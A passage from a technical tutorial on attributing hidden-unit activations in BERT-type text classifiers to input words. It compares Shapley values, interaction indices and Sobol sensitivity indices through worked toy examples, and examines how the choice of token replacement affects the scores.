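| Invented unit, output | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7/6, 7/6, 2/3 |
| Invented unit, pre-activation | 3 | −2 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 2 + z₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

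Dividing the scores by the activation would be misleading for the last unit, because "boring" accounts for the entire change but only a third of the activation. If the empty text gives a higher activation than the full text, the scores add up to a negative number even though the unit is active.

The empty-text value depends on what the software puts in place of the removed words. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, applied this regression to BERT-type classifiers and replaced each dropped token with the "unknown" token from the vocabulary, so their b₀ is the class score of a text made up of unknown tokens. A hidden unit's activation may not be zero on such a text, so measuring it takes one forward pass. An explanation should include this value with the scores and name the replacement used.

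Changing the replacement can also move credit between words. For example, a unit might be 1 only when both "terribly" and "boring" are present. If a mask token replaces removed words, each of the two gets one half. If "horribly" replaces "terribly" and the unit responds the same way to both, "terribly" gets 0 and "boring" gets 1. Sarpong and Commey give a numerical version of this example using the product x₁x₂, and argue that neither result is wrong because they come from different comparisons. They consider dependence on the reference a fault only if a researcher does not state the reference or presents the result as the one true attribution.

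Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether people want the comparison that Shapley values make. In everyday life, people explain why one thing happened rather than another that they might have expected. Shapley values explain why the activation is 3 rather than v(empty text), the activation for a review made up entirely of mask tokens, which nobody would expect to see. A neutral review could be a more meaningful reference, but there may be no obvious neutral counterpart for each word.

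### What equal shares hide

If a unit fires on "dull" or "boring", each word gets a Shapley value of one half. The scores are the same for a unit that fires only when both words are present, since whichever word is added last turns it on. They are also the same for a unit that adds 0.5 for each word.

| Unit | Shapley values | Occlusion scores | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" or "boring" | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | −1 |
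| "dull" and "boring" | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 for each word | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

Equal sharing can also make a phrase look weaker than it is. *Shapley Sets* (2023) discusses the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, which could describe a unit that adds 1 for "dull" and 2 for the phrase "fell flat". All three words get a Shapley value of 1, yet deleting either "fell" or "flat" lowers the activation by 2, twice as much as deleting "dull".

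Kumar and colleagues show that the problem gets worse when a function is a pure product. If every partial input gives zero, all the features get equal shares, whatever their values. The invented unit with a threshold of 4 has this problem too. Occlusion scored its three words equally, and each word's Shapley value is also the same, at 1/3.

The last column of the table gives the missing information, the interaction between words. For two words, this is the activation with both, minus the activation with each alone, plus the activation with neither. In a longer text, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the sets of other words that could already be present. For the invented unit, the index is 1.5 for "terribly" and "boring", and 0.5 for each of them with "film". A positive index means that the words reinforce each other, whereas for r, the pairwise comparison used for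 occlusion, a negative value means this.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, a family of scores that adds interactions among up to n features to the single-feature scores. When n equals the number of tokens, these scores become the full list of group contributions, which for the invented unit is 2, 1, 1 and −1. That list describes the response function completely but can have as many entries as there are presence vectors. Adding only the interactions between pairs is a compromise between completeness and length. Comparing the Shapley values with the occlusion scores is a check that takes less computation, and the two sets of scores differ for all three units in the table.

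### Accounting and mechanism

The scores 7/6, 7/6 and 2/3 are the invented unit's weights of 2, 2 and 1 minus 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3, and these deductions add up to the unit's threshold of 2. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total, so the threshold is subtracted from the words' scores even though it belongs to the unit and not to any word. The scores divide the total correctly, but they don't measure the strength of the unit's connections.

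Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the additivity rule. Without it, the other rules allow scores other than the Shapley values. For example, one could give zero to the dummies and divide the total equally among the rest, so the invented unit's scores would be 1, 1 and 1. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" rules, and point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning.

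Inside a network, though, sums of targets do have a meaning. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer plus a bias. Its Shapley values are therefore the same weighted sum of those activations' Shapley values, and the bias goes into the empty-text value. This makes additivity better justified for activations than for two unrelated predictions. The justification holds only up to the rectifier, which creates the interaction in the invented unit. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values match intuition for additive models, and their objection concerns models that are not additive.

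They also warn against using a score to decide what to change. The Shapley value of "boring" is 7/6, but deleting the word from the full review lowers the activation by 2. A writer who wants to know the effect of deleting one word needs the occlusion score, which is only one of the increases in activation that the Shapley value averages.

### Texts that no one would write

For a 20-word review, half the weight in each word's score comes from adding the word to texts with fewer than ten of the other 19 words. In one order out of 20, the word is added to an empty text. Few reviewers would write such texts, and the classifier was probably trained on nothing like them, so its activations on them may be a poor guide to how it processes real reviews.

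*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and argues that some sets of features should not count at all because they have no bearing on the prediction, whereas game theory treats every group of players as a possible team. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for some functions, irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones get zero. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing superfluous.

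Both cases are easy to construct for text. Suppose a crude detector of negativity gives 1 for "not" alone, 1 for "bad" alone and 0 for "not bad". Each word contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so both get a Shapley value of zero. But the activation depends on both words, since deleting either one raises it to 1. In the second case, a unit gives 3 if "awful" is present, 1 if only "dull" is present and 0 if neither is. In a review with both words, "awful" guarantees the 3, so "dull" is irrelevant by the definition above. "Dull" still gets a Shapley value of one half, because it raises the activation from 0 to 1 when it is added first.

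The score for "dull" is a reasonable measure of how the word can affect the unit, though it is wrong as an explanation of what keeps the activation at 3. The zeros for "not bad" are harder to defend, because a reader would conclude that neither word affects the unit.

One response is to leave out some of the texts, but leaving out every text with more than one word missing leads back to occlusion, which misses redundant words. Another is to leave out some of the orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over orders consistent with known causes and effects. In a sentence, one might add "terribly" only after "boring", the word it modifies. Three of the six orders remain, and the scores become 2 for "terribly", 1/3 for "boring" and 2/3 for "film". They still add up to 3, but "terribly" now gets six times as much as "boring". Kumar and colleagues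 regard such sensitivity to prior assumptions as a serious limitation.

### Phrases and sentences as players

Treating "terribly boring" as a single player removes the texts that contain only one of its two words. The phrase raises the activation by 2 if it is added before "film" and by 3 if it is added after, so it gets the average, 2.5, and "film" gets 0.5. Adding the separate scores of "terribly" and "boring" gives 7/3, or about 2.33. Both calculations divide the same total of 3, but they divide the interactions with "film" differently.

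Zafar and colleagues describe two ways to score sentences. The indirect method adds up the token scores within each sentence, and the direct method drops whole sentences from the text. The direct method has far fewer combinations to evaluate, and its scores varied less between runs. In their study, people also labelled texts more accurately when the highlighting covered whole sentences instead of single words.

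Grouping can also correct for redundant words, which change the shares of the other words in the text. Suppose a unit fires when a review contains "film" and at least one negative word. In "dull film", each word gets 1/2. In "dull, boring film", the unit has the same value, but "film" gets 2/3, while "dull" and "boring" get 1/6 each. The negative words' total drops from 1/2 to 1/3 because the reviewer used two of them. Kumar and colleagues derive the same shift for a dataset where one feature duplicates another. Treating "dull, boring" as one player restores the equal split.

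This requires knowing which words to group. *Shapley Sets* proposes finding the groups from the function itself, by putting features that interact into the same set and crediting the set as a whole. "Fell flat" would then get 2 and "dull" 1. But in the invented unit, every word interacts with every other, so the only group is the entire text, with a score of 3.

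## Sobol indices divide up the variance of the activation

Sobol indices score a token by how much of the activation's variation it causes when the software removes words at random. Randomly removing words from "terribly boring film" makes the invented unit's activation vary between 0 and 3. Some of this variation comes from the presence or absence of "boring" alone, and some comes from "boring" changing the effect of "terribly". One kind of index counts only the first part, and another counts both.

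The mathematician Ilya Sobol published the indices in 1993. Researchers in physics and economics have long used them to find which inputs of a complicated model cause most of the variation in its output. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), Fel, Cadène and colleagues applied them to neural networks by treating the random removals as the inputs. They explained class scores, mostly of image classifiers.

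### Single, pairwise and higher terms

Suppose the software keeps each word with probability q, independently of the others. The activation v(z) is then a random number, which the Hoeffding decomposition splits into a constant, a term for each word, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all d words:

v(z) = v₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ(zᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ vᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) + … + v₁…d(z₁, …, z_d).

The constant v₀ is the average activation. The other terms are

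vᵢ(zᵢ) = E[v | zᵢ] − v₀,

vᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = E[v | zᵢ, zⱼ] − vᵢ(zᵢ) − vⱼ(zⱼ) − v₀,

and likewise for larger groups: take the average activation given the words in the group, then subtract every term for a smaller group inside it.

With q = ½, all eight versions of "terribly boring film" are equally likely, and their average activation is 0.875. The four versions with "boring" average 1.5 and the four without it average 0.25. The term for "boring" is therefore +0.625 or −0.625, and its variance is 0.625² ≈ 0.391.

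The terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the activation, which is 1.109.

| Term | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| "terribly" | 0.391 | 35.2% |
| "boring" | 0.391 | 35.2% |
| "film" | 0.141 | 12.7% |
| "terribly" and "boring" | 0.141 | 12.7% |
| "terribly" and "film" | 0.016 | 1.4% |
| "boring" and "film" | 0.016 | 1.4% |
| all three | 0.016 | 1.4% |

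The group contributions behind the Shapley values (2, 1, 1 and −1) also split v into terms, but they start from the empty text and do not depend on q. The Hoeffding terms start from the average activation, so they change with the removal rate.

The variances add up only if the removals are independent. Dependence between the words themselves doesn't matter, because only the removals are random. The LIME package's removals are correlated, so its altered texts are unsuitable for this decomposition.

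### First-order and total indices

The first-order index of a token is its own term's share of the variance. The total index adds the shares of all larger groups that contain the token:

Sᵢ = Var(E[v | zᵢ]) / Var(v),

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(v | all tokens except i)] / Var(v).

The numerator of the total index is the variance that remains, on average, once the presence or absence of every other token is known.

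| Word | First-order index | Total index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| terribly | 0.352 | 0.507 | 0.155 |
| boring | 0.352 | 0.507 | 0.155 |
| film | 0.127 | 0.169 | 0.042 |

Both indices have a simple form for tokens that are either present or absent. Let Δᵢ be the rise in activation when token i joins a random set of the other tokens. Then

Sᵢ = q(1 − q) · (E[Δᵢ])² / Var(v),

S_Tᵢ = q(1 − q) · E[Δᵢ²] / Var(v).

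For "boring", the four rises are 0, 2, 1 and 2, the same ones that LIME and KernelSHAP average. Their mean is 1.25 and their mean square is 2.25. Multiplying 1.25² by ¼ and dividing by 1.109 gives 0.352, and doing the same with 2.25 gives 0.507.

The gap between the two indices is proportional to the variance of the rises. It is zero if a word always adds the same amount, and positive if the word's effect depends on the other words. "Film" adds 1 unless it arrives first, so its effect is fairly constant and its gap is small. Interpreto's reference page *Sobol Attribution* describes first-order effects as "main" and total effects as "interaction", but the total index also includes the main effect, so only the gap measures interaction.

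The three first-order indices add up to 0.83, which is also the R² of the equally weighted LIME surrogate. The two values must be equal because the single-word terms together form the best additive approximation to v. The remaining 17% of the variance comes from interactions between words.

The total indices add up to 1.18 because they count larger groups more than once, as the occlusion scores do. The same relation appears in the study of functions with on/off inputs, where the numerator of an input's total index is called its influence. O'Donnell and Tan (2013), in *A composition theorem for the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture*, write the total influence as a sum over groups, with each group's squared coefficient multiplied by its number of members. *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (2024) uses the same kind of expansion for real-valued functions and any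 keep rate, which is the setting of v(z).

The total index squares each change in activation before averaging, so increases and decreases can't cancel. The crude detector of negativity from the discussion of Shapley values gives 1 for "not" alone, 1 for "bad" alone and 0 for "not bad". Both words have a Shapley value of zero. With q = ½, both have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. All the variation comes from the interaction between the words, and the total indices show that both affect the unit.

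Fel and colleagues describe the first-order index as an approximation to occlusion because both consider one region at a time. The resemblance is loose, since occlusion leaves all the other tokens in place while the first-order index averages over their random removal. For the unit that fires on "dull" or "boring", occlusion gives both words zero, but with q = ½ each word has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

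### The algorithm

Calculating the indices exactly requires all 2^d altered texts. The algorithm of Fel and colleagues estimates the indices from a sample of these texts by comparing pairs that differ in at most one word.

1. Generate two matrices A and B, each with N rows and d columns of numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Round each number to 0 or 1, so that each row becomes a presence vector.
3. For each token i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Call the result C⁽ⁱ⁾.
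4. Run the network on the texts for all rows of A, B and every C⁽ⁱ⁾, and record the target.
5. Calculate the indices from the differences between matching rows.

The numbers come from a Sobol sequence, which is a low-discrepancy sequence, meaning that its points cover the space of possible values more evenly than random points do. The usual way to obtain the two matrices is to generate N points with 2d coordinates each, then use the first d coordinates of each point for A and the rest for B (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020, *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*).

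Fel and colleagues round the mask values only for text, keeping a word if its value is greater than 0.5 and removing it otherwise. In images, a value of 0.7 can dim a region by 30%, but there is no equally natural way to remove 30% of a word.

One row from each matrix shows how the swaps work. Suppose A's row is (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), which rounds to "terribly film", and B's row is (0.2, 0.7, 0.9), which rounds to "boring film".

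| Text | Values | Words kept | v(z) | Squared difference from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | terribly film | 1 | |
| "terribly" swapped | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | film | 0 | 1 |
| "boring" swapped | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | terribly boring film | 3 | 4 |
| "film" swapped | 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | terribly film | 1 | 0 |

Jansen's estimator averages these squared differences over the N rows:

S_Tᵢ ≈ Σⱼ (v(Aⱼ) − v(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2N·V),

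where V is the variance of the target over the rows of A. It works because half the expected squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. Row j of A and row j of C⁽ⁱ⁾ agree on every token except i, for which they have independent draws. Half their average squared difference is therefore the variance due to token i when the others stay fixed.

Rows of B and C⁽ⁱ⁾ share only the draw for token i, so half their average squared difference measures the variance that remains when only that token is fixed. Subtracting it from the total leaves the first-order part:

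Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σⱼ (v(Bⱼ) − v(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2N·V).

For an activation, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
P = sobol_sequence(N, 2*d)
A, B = P[:, :d], P[:, d:]
fA = g(texts(A > 0.5))
fB = g(texts(B > 0.5))
V  = variance(fA)

for i in 0 … d-1:
    C = copy(A)
    C[:, i] = B[:, i]
    fC = g(texts(C > 0.5))
    total[i] = mean((fA - fC)²) / (2*V)
    first[i] = 1 - mean((fB - fC)²) / (2*V)
```

This takes N(d + 2) forward passes: N for A, N for B and N for each of the d tokens. With N = 32, the value Fel and colleagues used for images, a 20-word text takes 704 passes. The total indices don't use the target's values on B, so skipping those passes reduces the count to N(d + 1).

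Rounding wastes many of the other passes. If a word's values in A and B round to the same result, as they did for "film", the swap leaves the text unchanged. At a keep rate of one half, this happens in about half the swaps. The software can skip these passes, but they still count as zeros in the average. It is more efficient to flip token i in every row of A, so that every comparison measures an addition or removal, and put the squared differences into the formula with E[Δᵢ²].

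Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators of the total index on test functions with 3 to 100 inputs. They randomly varied the sampling method, the number of runs and the distribution of the inputs so that the results would not depend on one setting. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate at both ranking the inputs and approximating the true indices. The inputs were continuous, so the comparison is only indirect evidence for using Jansen's estimator on text.

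The case for using the Sobol sequence is weaker here. Fel and colleagues note that it converges faster only if the function is sufficiently regular, but rounding turns the target into a step function. Puy and colleagues cite work by Kucherenko and others in which ordinary random sampling could be more accurate when high-order interactions are important. Such interactions are common in sparse units. If a unit fires only when five particular words are all present, interactions account for 84% of its variance at a keep rate of one half.

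Interpreto's users must choose between first-order and total indices, and can replace the Sobol sequence with either of two other samplers. Another library, Xplique, requires N to be a power of two (*Sobol Attribution Method*). Its routine divides images into a grid, so it cannot be used directly on text, but the target can be any scalar returned by a custom function.

### The removal rate changes the indices

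Rounding at 0.5 removes half the words on average. Fel and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.05, which keeps each word with probability 0.95. The table gives the invented unit's indices at four keep rates.

| Keep rate q | "terribly" and "boring", first-order | "terribly" and "boring", total | "film", first-order | "film", total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.638 | 0.086 | 0.239 |
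| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.507 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| 0.95 | 0.439 | 0.446 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
| 1 (limit) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

When removals are rare, nearly every altered text has either no word missing or just one. The rise Δᵢ then almost always equals the occlusion score φᵢ, so both indices approach

φᵢ² / Σₖ φₖ².

The occlusion scores are 2, 2 and 1. Squaring them and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The gap also disappears, because joint removals are too rare for interactions to contribute much variance.

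After Fel and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, Sobol indices did about as well as occlusion in a word-deletion test, as the formula predicts. This shows that Sobol indices can approximate occlusion, but not that they add anything to it.

A lower removal rate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a unit adds 1 if the text contains "dull" or "boring", and another 0.4 if it contains "film". If a text contains all three words and each is kept with probability q = 0.5, the total indices are 0.55 each for "dull" and "boring" and 0.18 for "film". At q = 0.95, they are 0.24 each and 0.75. The activation drops by 1 only when both negative words are removed, which rarely happens at the lower removal rate.

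Without the contribution from "film", every occlusion score for this unit is zero, and the expression above for the limit becomes zero divided by zero. The indices still converge, but to a different limit.

| The unit fires if the text contains | First-order, q = 0.5 | Total, q = 0.5 | First-order, q = 0.95 | Total, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" or "boring" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
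| "dull" and "boring" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

At q = 0.5, the indices are the same for a unit that needs only one of two words and a unit that needs both. At q = 0.95, they differ clearly in theory, but the first unit turns off only when both words are missing, which happens in one text out of 400. A sample of 32 texts will usually contain no such case, which makes the estimated variance zero. A moderate rate such as q = 0.8 is a reasonable compromise when the sample is small.

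The keep rate also connects the four methods. For "boring" in the invented unit, the average rise at keep rate q is 3q − q². This is 2 at q = 1, the occlusion score, and 1.25 at q = ½, the slope from LIME with equal weights. Its average over all keep rates from 0 to 1 is

3/2 − 1/3 = 7/6,

the Shapley value. *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) states this relation for monotone on/off functions, in which adding a token can turn the output on but never off: the Shapley value is the average of the influence over all keep rates. Sobol indices use a single keep rate, so an explanation should state which one.

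### The indices have no sign

Squaring the changes in activation keeps them from cancelling but discards their direction, so a word that lowers a unit's activation gets the same kind of score as a word that raises it.

The unit described earlier subtracts 3 from its sum if the text contains "not". On "not a terribly boring film", its total indices at a keep rate of one half are 0.63 for "not", 0.38 each for "terribly" and "boring", 0.13 for "film" and 0 for "a". "Not" gets the highest score because it turns the unit off whatever other words are present, so a high score doesn't show that a word activates the unit.

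Fel and colleagues repair this by borrowing the sign of the occlusion score:

signed S_Tᵢ = S_Tᵢ · sign(g(x) − g(x without i)).

This takes another d + 1 passes. It correctly gives "not" a negative score, −0.63, because removing the word raises the activation from 0 to 3. But removing "terribly", "boring" or "film" alone leaves the activation at 0. The sign function returns 0 for a difference of 0, so the scores of all three words become 0. Redundant words have the same problem. For the unit that fires on "dull" or "boring", the signed indices of both words are 0.

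The sign of the average rise is a better choice for activations that are often exactly zero. The software can estimate the average rise without further passes by taking the average activation of the rows of A with the token and subtracting the average of the rows without it. In the example, "not" stays negative and the three other words become positive. The average rise can also be zero, as it is for "not" and "bad" in the crude detector. No single sign would be correct in that case, because each word raises the activation in one context and lowers it in another.

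Fel and colleagues recommend the signed version for images that may contain several classes of object and the unsigned version for images that contain only one. When there are several, covering an object of another class can cause the most variance in the score being explained. Text has a similar problem when one passage excites a unit and another suppresses it, as in a review that praises the acting but complains about the plot.

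*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) gets a sign in another way. It studies how parts of a language model affect its output, so the activations are the inputs of the analysis and not its target, as is also the case when *COCKATIEL* ranks concepts by total Sobol indices. For each part, it calculates one index after replacing the part's activation with one from another text and a second after setting the activation to zero, then subtracts the second from the first. A positive difference means that the wrong content disrupts the output more than no content does. The sign doesn't show whether the part raises or lowers the output.

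### Silent units and weak units

The indices are undefined if a unit is zero on every sampled text, which can happen even when the unit is active on the original text. At a keep rate of one half, a unit that needs five particular words is active on one in 32 texts. If A has 32 independently drawn rows, none of them activates the unit in 36% of runs. If one of the swapped texts does activate it in such a run, the estimator divides a positive number by zero.

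Raising the keep rate to 0.95 makes the same unit active on 77% of texts. Explaining the pre-activation instead avoids the problem altogether, as long as the words affect it. For the invented unit, the pre-activation has no interactions, so both indices equal 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 at every keep rate.

When the sample contains a few active texts, the total indices show the needed words more clearly than LIME's slopes do. For the unit that needs five words, at a keep rate of one half, each slope is only 0.06 and each first-order index is 0.03, but each total index is 0.52. The estimates may still be poor because they rest on so few active texts. An estimate of a total index can exceed 1, although the true index cannot. Guo and colleagues use such values as a warning that an intervention has produced unrealistic activations. When tokens are removed independently, however, a value above 1 can only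 be a sampling error, so it is a reason to run more texts.

Dividing by the variance also discards the size of the activation. If one unit rises to 3 on "terribly boring film" and another follows the same pattern but rises only to 0.03, their indices are identical, so a display of the indices can look just as striking for a unit that barely responds to the text. If the activation varies only because of rounding errors, the indices divide up those errors. The software should therefore report V along with the indices, and skip calculating them when V is negligible compared with the unit's usual variance.

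One can also undo the normalisation and the squaring. The quantity

√(S_Tᵢ · V / (q(1 − q)))

is the root mean square of the rises, in the units of the activation. For the invented unit it is 1.5 for "terribly" and "boring" and 0.87 for "film". The total indices make "boring" look three times as important as "film", while on this scale the ratio is about 1.7. For the weaker unit, all these values are a hundred times smaller.

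To compare different units, one can divide by each unit's variance over a reference set of texts instead of its variance under removals from one text. Guo and colleagues divide by a similar quantity, the variance of the model's output over many prompts. With this kind of denominator, a unit that hardly responds to a text's words gets low scores for all of them. The scores are no longer shares of a total, so a score above 1 does not indicate an error.

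## How a removed token is represented

All four methods compare values of v(z), which depend on what replaces a removed token. Changing the replacement can change the scores, and even their order, for the same text, unit and method.

### Seven replacements

| Replacement | What the encoder receives | Length and positions | Present in fine-tuning data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | only the remaining tokens | shorter, later tokens move left | ordinary tokens, but often broken grammar |
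| Mask token | the mask token's vector | unchanged | no, only in pre-training |
| Unknown token | the unknown token's vector | unchanged | rarely |
| Padding token | the padding token's vector | unchanged | yes, but with attention to it blocked |
| Blocked attention | all tokens, but no position reads the removed one | unchanged | only for padding |
| Zero embedding | a vector of zeros | unchanged | no |
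| Sampled word | another word | unchanged if the token counts match | mostly ordinary text |

Deleting one word often leaves a readable text, but it can change the meaning, for example when "not boring" becomes "boring". Deleting half the words usually makes the text ungrammatical.

During pre-training, BERT learns to predict words hidden by the mask token. Only about 15% of positions are hidden, so a text with half its words masked is unusual even compared with the pre-training texts. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) left the mask token out of its comparison because the token never appears when the classifier itself is trained. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) says instead that masking a word cancels its meaning without producing an unfamiliar input. For a fine-tuned BERT classifier,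 this is true only if the fine-tuning texts also contained masks.

The unknown token stands for text outside the vocabulary. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so it rarely needs this token. The LIME package's default replacement string, "UNKWORDZ", is not a single entry in BERT's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into several pieces and each removal can make the text longer. Using the tokenizer's own mask or unknown token as the replacement string avoids this.

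Padding fills out short texts in a batch, and the attention mask normally keeps the encoder from attending to it. If the software replaces a token with padding but leaves the mask unchanged, the encoder processes a vector that had no influence on the classifier's output during training. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) nevertheless uses padding to remove question tokens from the input of a vision-language model. Kim and colleagues call this replacement "zero" because the padding token has ID 0, but its embedding is generally not a vector of zeros.

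Blocking attention leaves the token in the sequence but sets every attention weight on it to zero and rescales the other weights to add up to one. Suppose "film" gives weights of 0.2 to "terribly", 0.5 to "boring" and 0.3 to itself. Blocking "boring" changes them to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The block must apply in every layer, because the vectors of other tokens would pick up information from "boring" in any layer without it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) prefers this to deletion, which changes token positions and requires tokenizing the text again.

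A blocked token still has its own hidden vector, which starts from the token's original embedding. If the target is a mean or maximum over positions, the pooling has to skip that vector. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a similar problem with a mask of zeros. In a classifier that averages over all tokens, even a completely masked text did not give equal class probabilities. The remedy was to apply the mask again just before averaging.

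BERT's input vectors are sums that include a token embedding and a position embedding, so a token can be zeroed in two ways. Zeroing only the token embedding keeps the position information, while zeroing the whole sum removes both. The occlusion method in Inseq, a library for explaining text generators, replaces a token's whole embedding with a baseline vector. It then takes the absolute value of each score, so the scores don't show whether a word raises or lowers the target.

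Inseq also offers value zeroing, which acts inside a layer. It sets a token's value vectors to zero and compares the hidden states with and without this change. It does not rescale the attention weights, so "film" in the example would still attend to "terribly" with weight 0.2 and to itself with weight 0.3, but the remaining 0.5 would contribute nothing.

### Units that respond to the mask token

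A hidden unit may respond to the mask token itself. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, ran a pre-trained RoBERTa on 5 million tokens of text, once with 15% masked and once with none masked. For each layer, they counted how many directions in the hidden space account for 90% of the variation. The count was generally lower for the intact text, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They conclude that some dimensions represent only mask tokens and are inactive on ordinary text.

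Their explanation is that all mask tokens start with the same vector, apart from their position. To predict the missing words, the encoder has to fill these vectors with information from the context, which takes up space in the representation. The experiment doesn't show how many neurons in a classifier respond to masks, because it used a pre-trained model without fine-tuning and because a direction can be spread over many neurons. But it does make such neurons plausible.

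Suppose each mask token adds 1 to the invented unit's sum:

g = max(0, 2z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + k − 2),

where k is the number of masked words. Since k = 3 − z₁ − z₂ − z₃, this simplifies to

g = z₁ + z₂ + 1.

Masking "film" removes 1 from the sum and adds 1 back, so the word drops out of the formula. Occlusion, LIME without a penalty and KernelSHAP all give scores of 1, 1 and 0, and at a keep rate of one half the Sobol indices are ½, ½ and 0. The interaction between the words also drops out, so the methods agree better than before, but all four are wrong about "film". With deletion, they all give it a positive score.

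This problem may not affect a class logit. Suppose the classifier also has a second unit that falls by 1 for each mask, and the logit is the sum of the two units. Masking "film" then lowers the logit by 1 and masking "boring" lowers it by 2, the same as with deletion. The later layers and the classification head cancel the response to the mask, but an explanation of the first unit uses its activation before this happens.

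Nothing guarantees this cancellation, since fine-tuning normally includes no masks. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token. Fine-tuning never included this input, so the model's output for it depends largely on the initial weights and the random seed. Every word's score is a difference from this arbitrary output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data.

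A correction from 2026 works only for logits. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study how removals push a classifier's predictions towards certain classes. They leave the model unchanged and pass its logits ℓ through a small linear layer,

R(ℓ) = Wℓ + b,

trained so that the prediction for an altered input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. For two classes, this layer has only six parameters. It reduced the shift in class frequencies across medical images, tables and text, often as well as retraining did. The text tests used Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical questions.

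Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial effect in the output. However, correcting the output can work even if the hidden layers respond strongly to the replacement, and the correction does not change activations read from those layers. Rescaling and shifting one unit's activation on altered texts would not help much either, because the order of the occlusion scores stays the same as long as the scale factor is positive.

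A simple way to test a unit for a mask response is to mask words such as "the" and "a" in many texts and see whether the activation shifts by a similar amount each time. For an SAE latent, one can also compare the autoencoder's reconstruction error on intact and altered texts. If the error is much larger on the altered texts, their hidden vectors are unlike those the autoencoder was trained on, so its latents may be unreliable there.

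### Texts outside the training data

An altered text is out of distribution if it is unlike the texts in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy for five ways of replacing a removed token: blocked attention, the mask token, deletion, a zero embedding and words sampled from a language model. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers with different random seeds on each of two datasets, SST-2 for the sentiment of film reviews and SNLI for logical relations between sentences. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded the accuracy. They removed the same tokens for every replacement, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement.

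Blocked attention and the mask token preserved accuracy best. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best replacement by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, a zero embedding did up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token in BERT, and deletion did up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention in RoBERTa. Sampled words regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best replacement.

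Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the classifier, especially when a language model samples the replacement words. If it replaces "masterpiece" with "failure", a good classifier should change its answer, but this counts as an error in the experiment. Accuracy also depends only on the final class, so a replacement that rarely changes the class could still disturb the activation of a neuron in layer 9.

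As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This reduced the loss of accuracy under removal by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) proposes similar training to improve classification itself, replacing each input token with the mask token at a fixed probability.

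Any training on masked inputs has to happen before anyone chooses a unit to explain. Retraining changes the weights, so the 212th coordinate of a layer may no longer detect the same thing, and any concepts or autoencoders have to be fitted again. An explanation of the retrained network therefore doesn't explain the original. The labels supervise only the class, so hidden units can still respond to masks as long as later layers compensate.

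### Words sampled from a language model

A language model can fill the gap with words that fit the context. For a single missing token i, the target's value then becomes an average,

v(x without i) = Σ_w p(w | other tokens) · g(x with w in place of i),

where p is the probability that the language model gives to word w.

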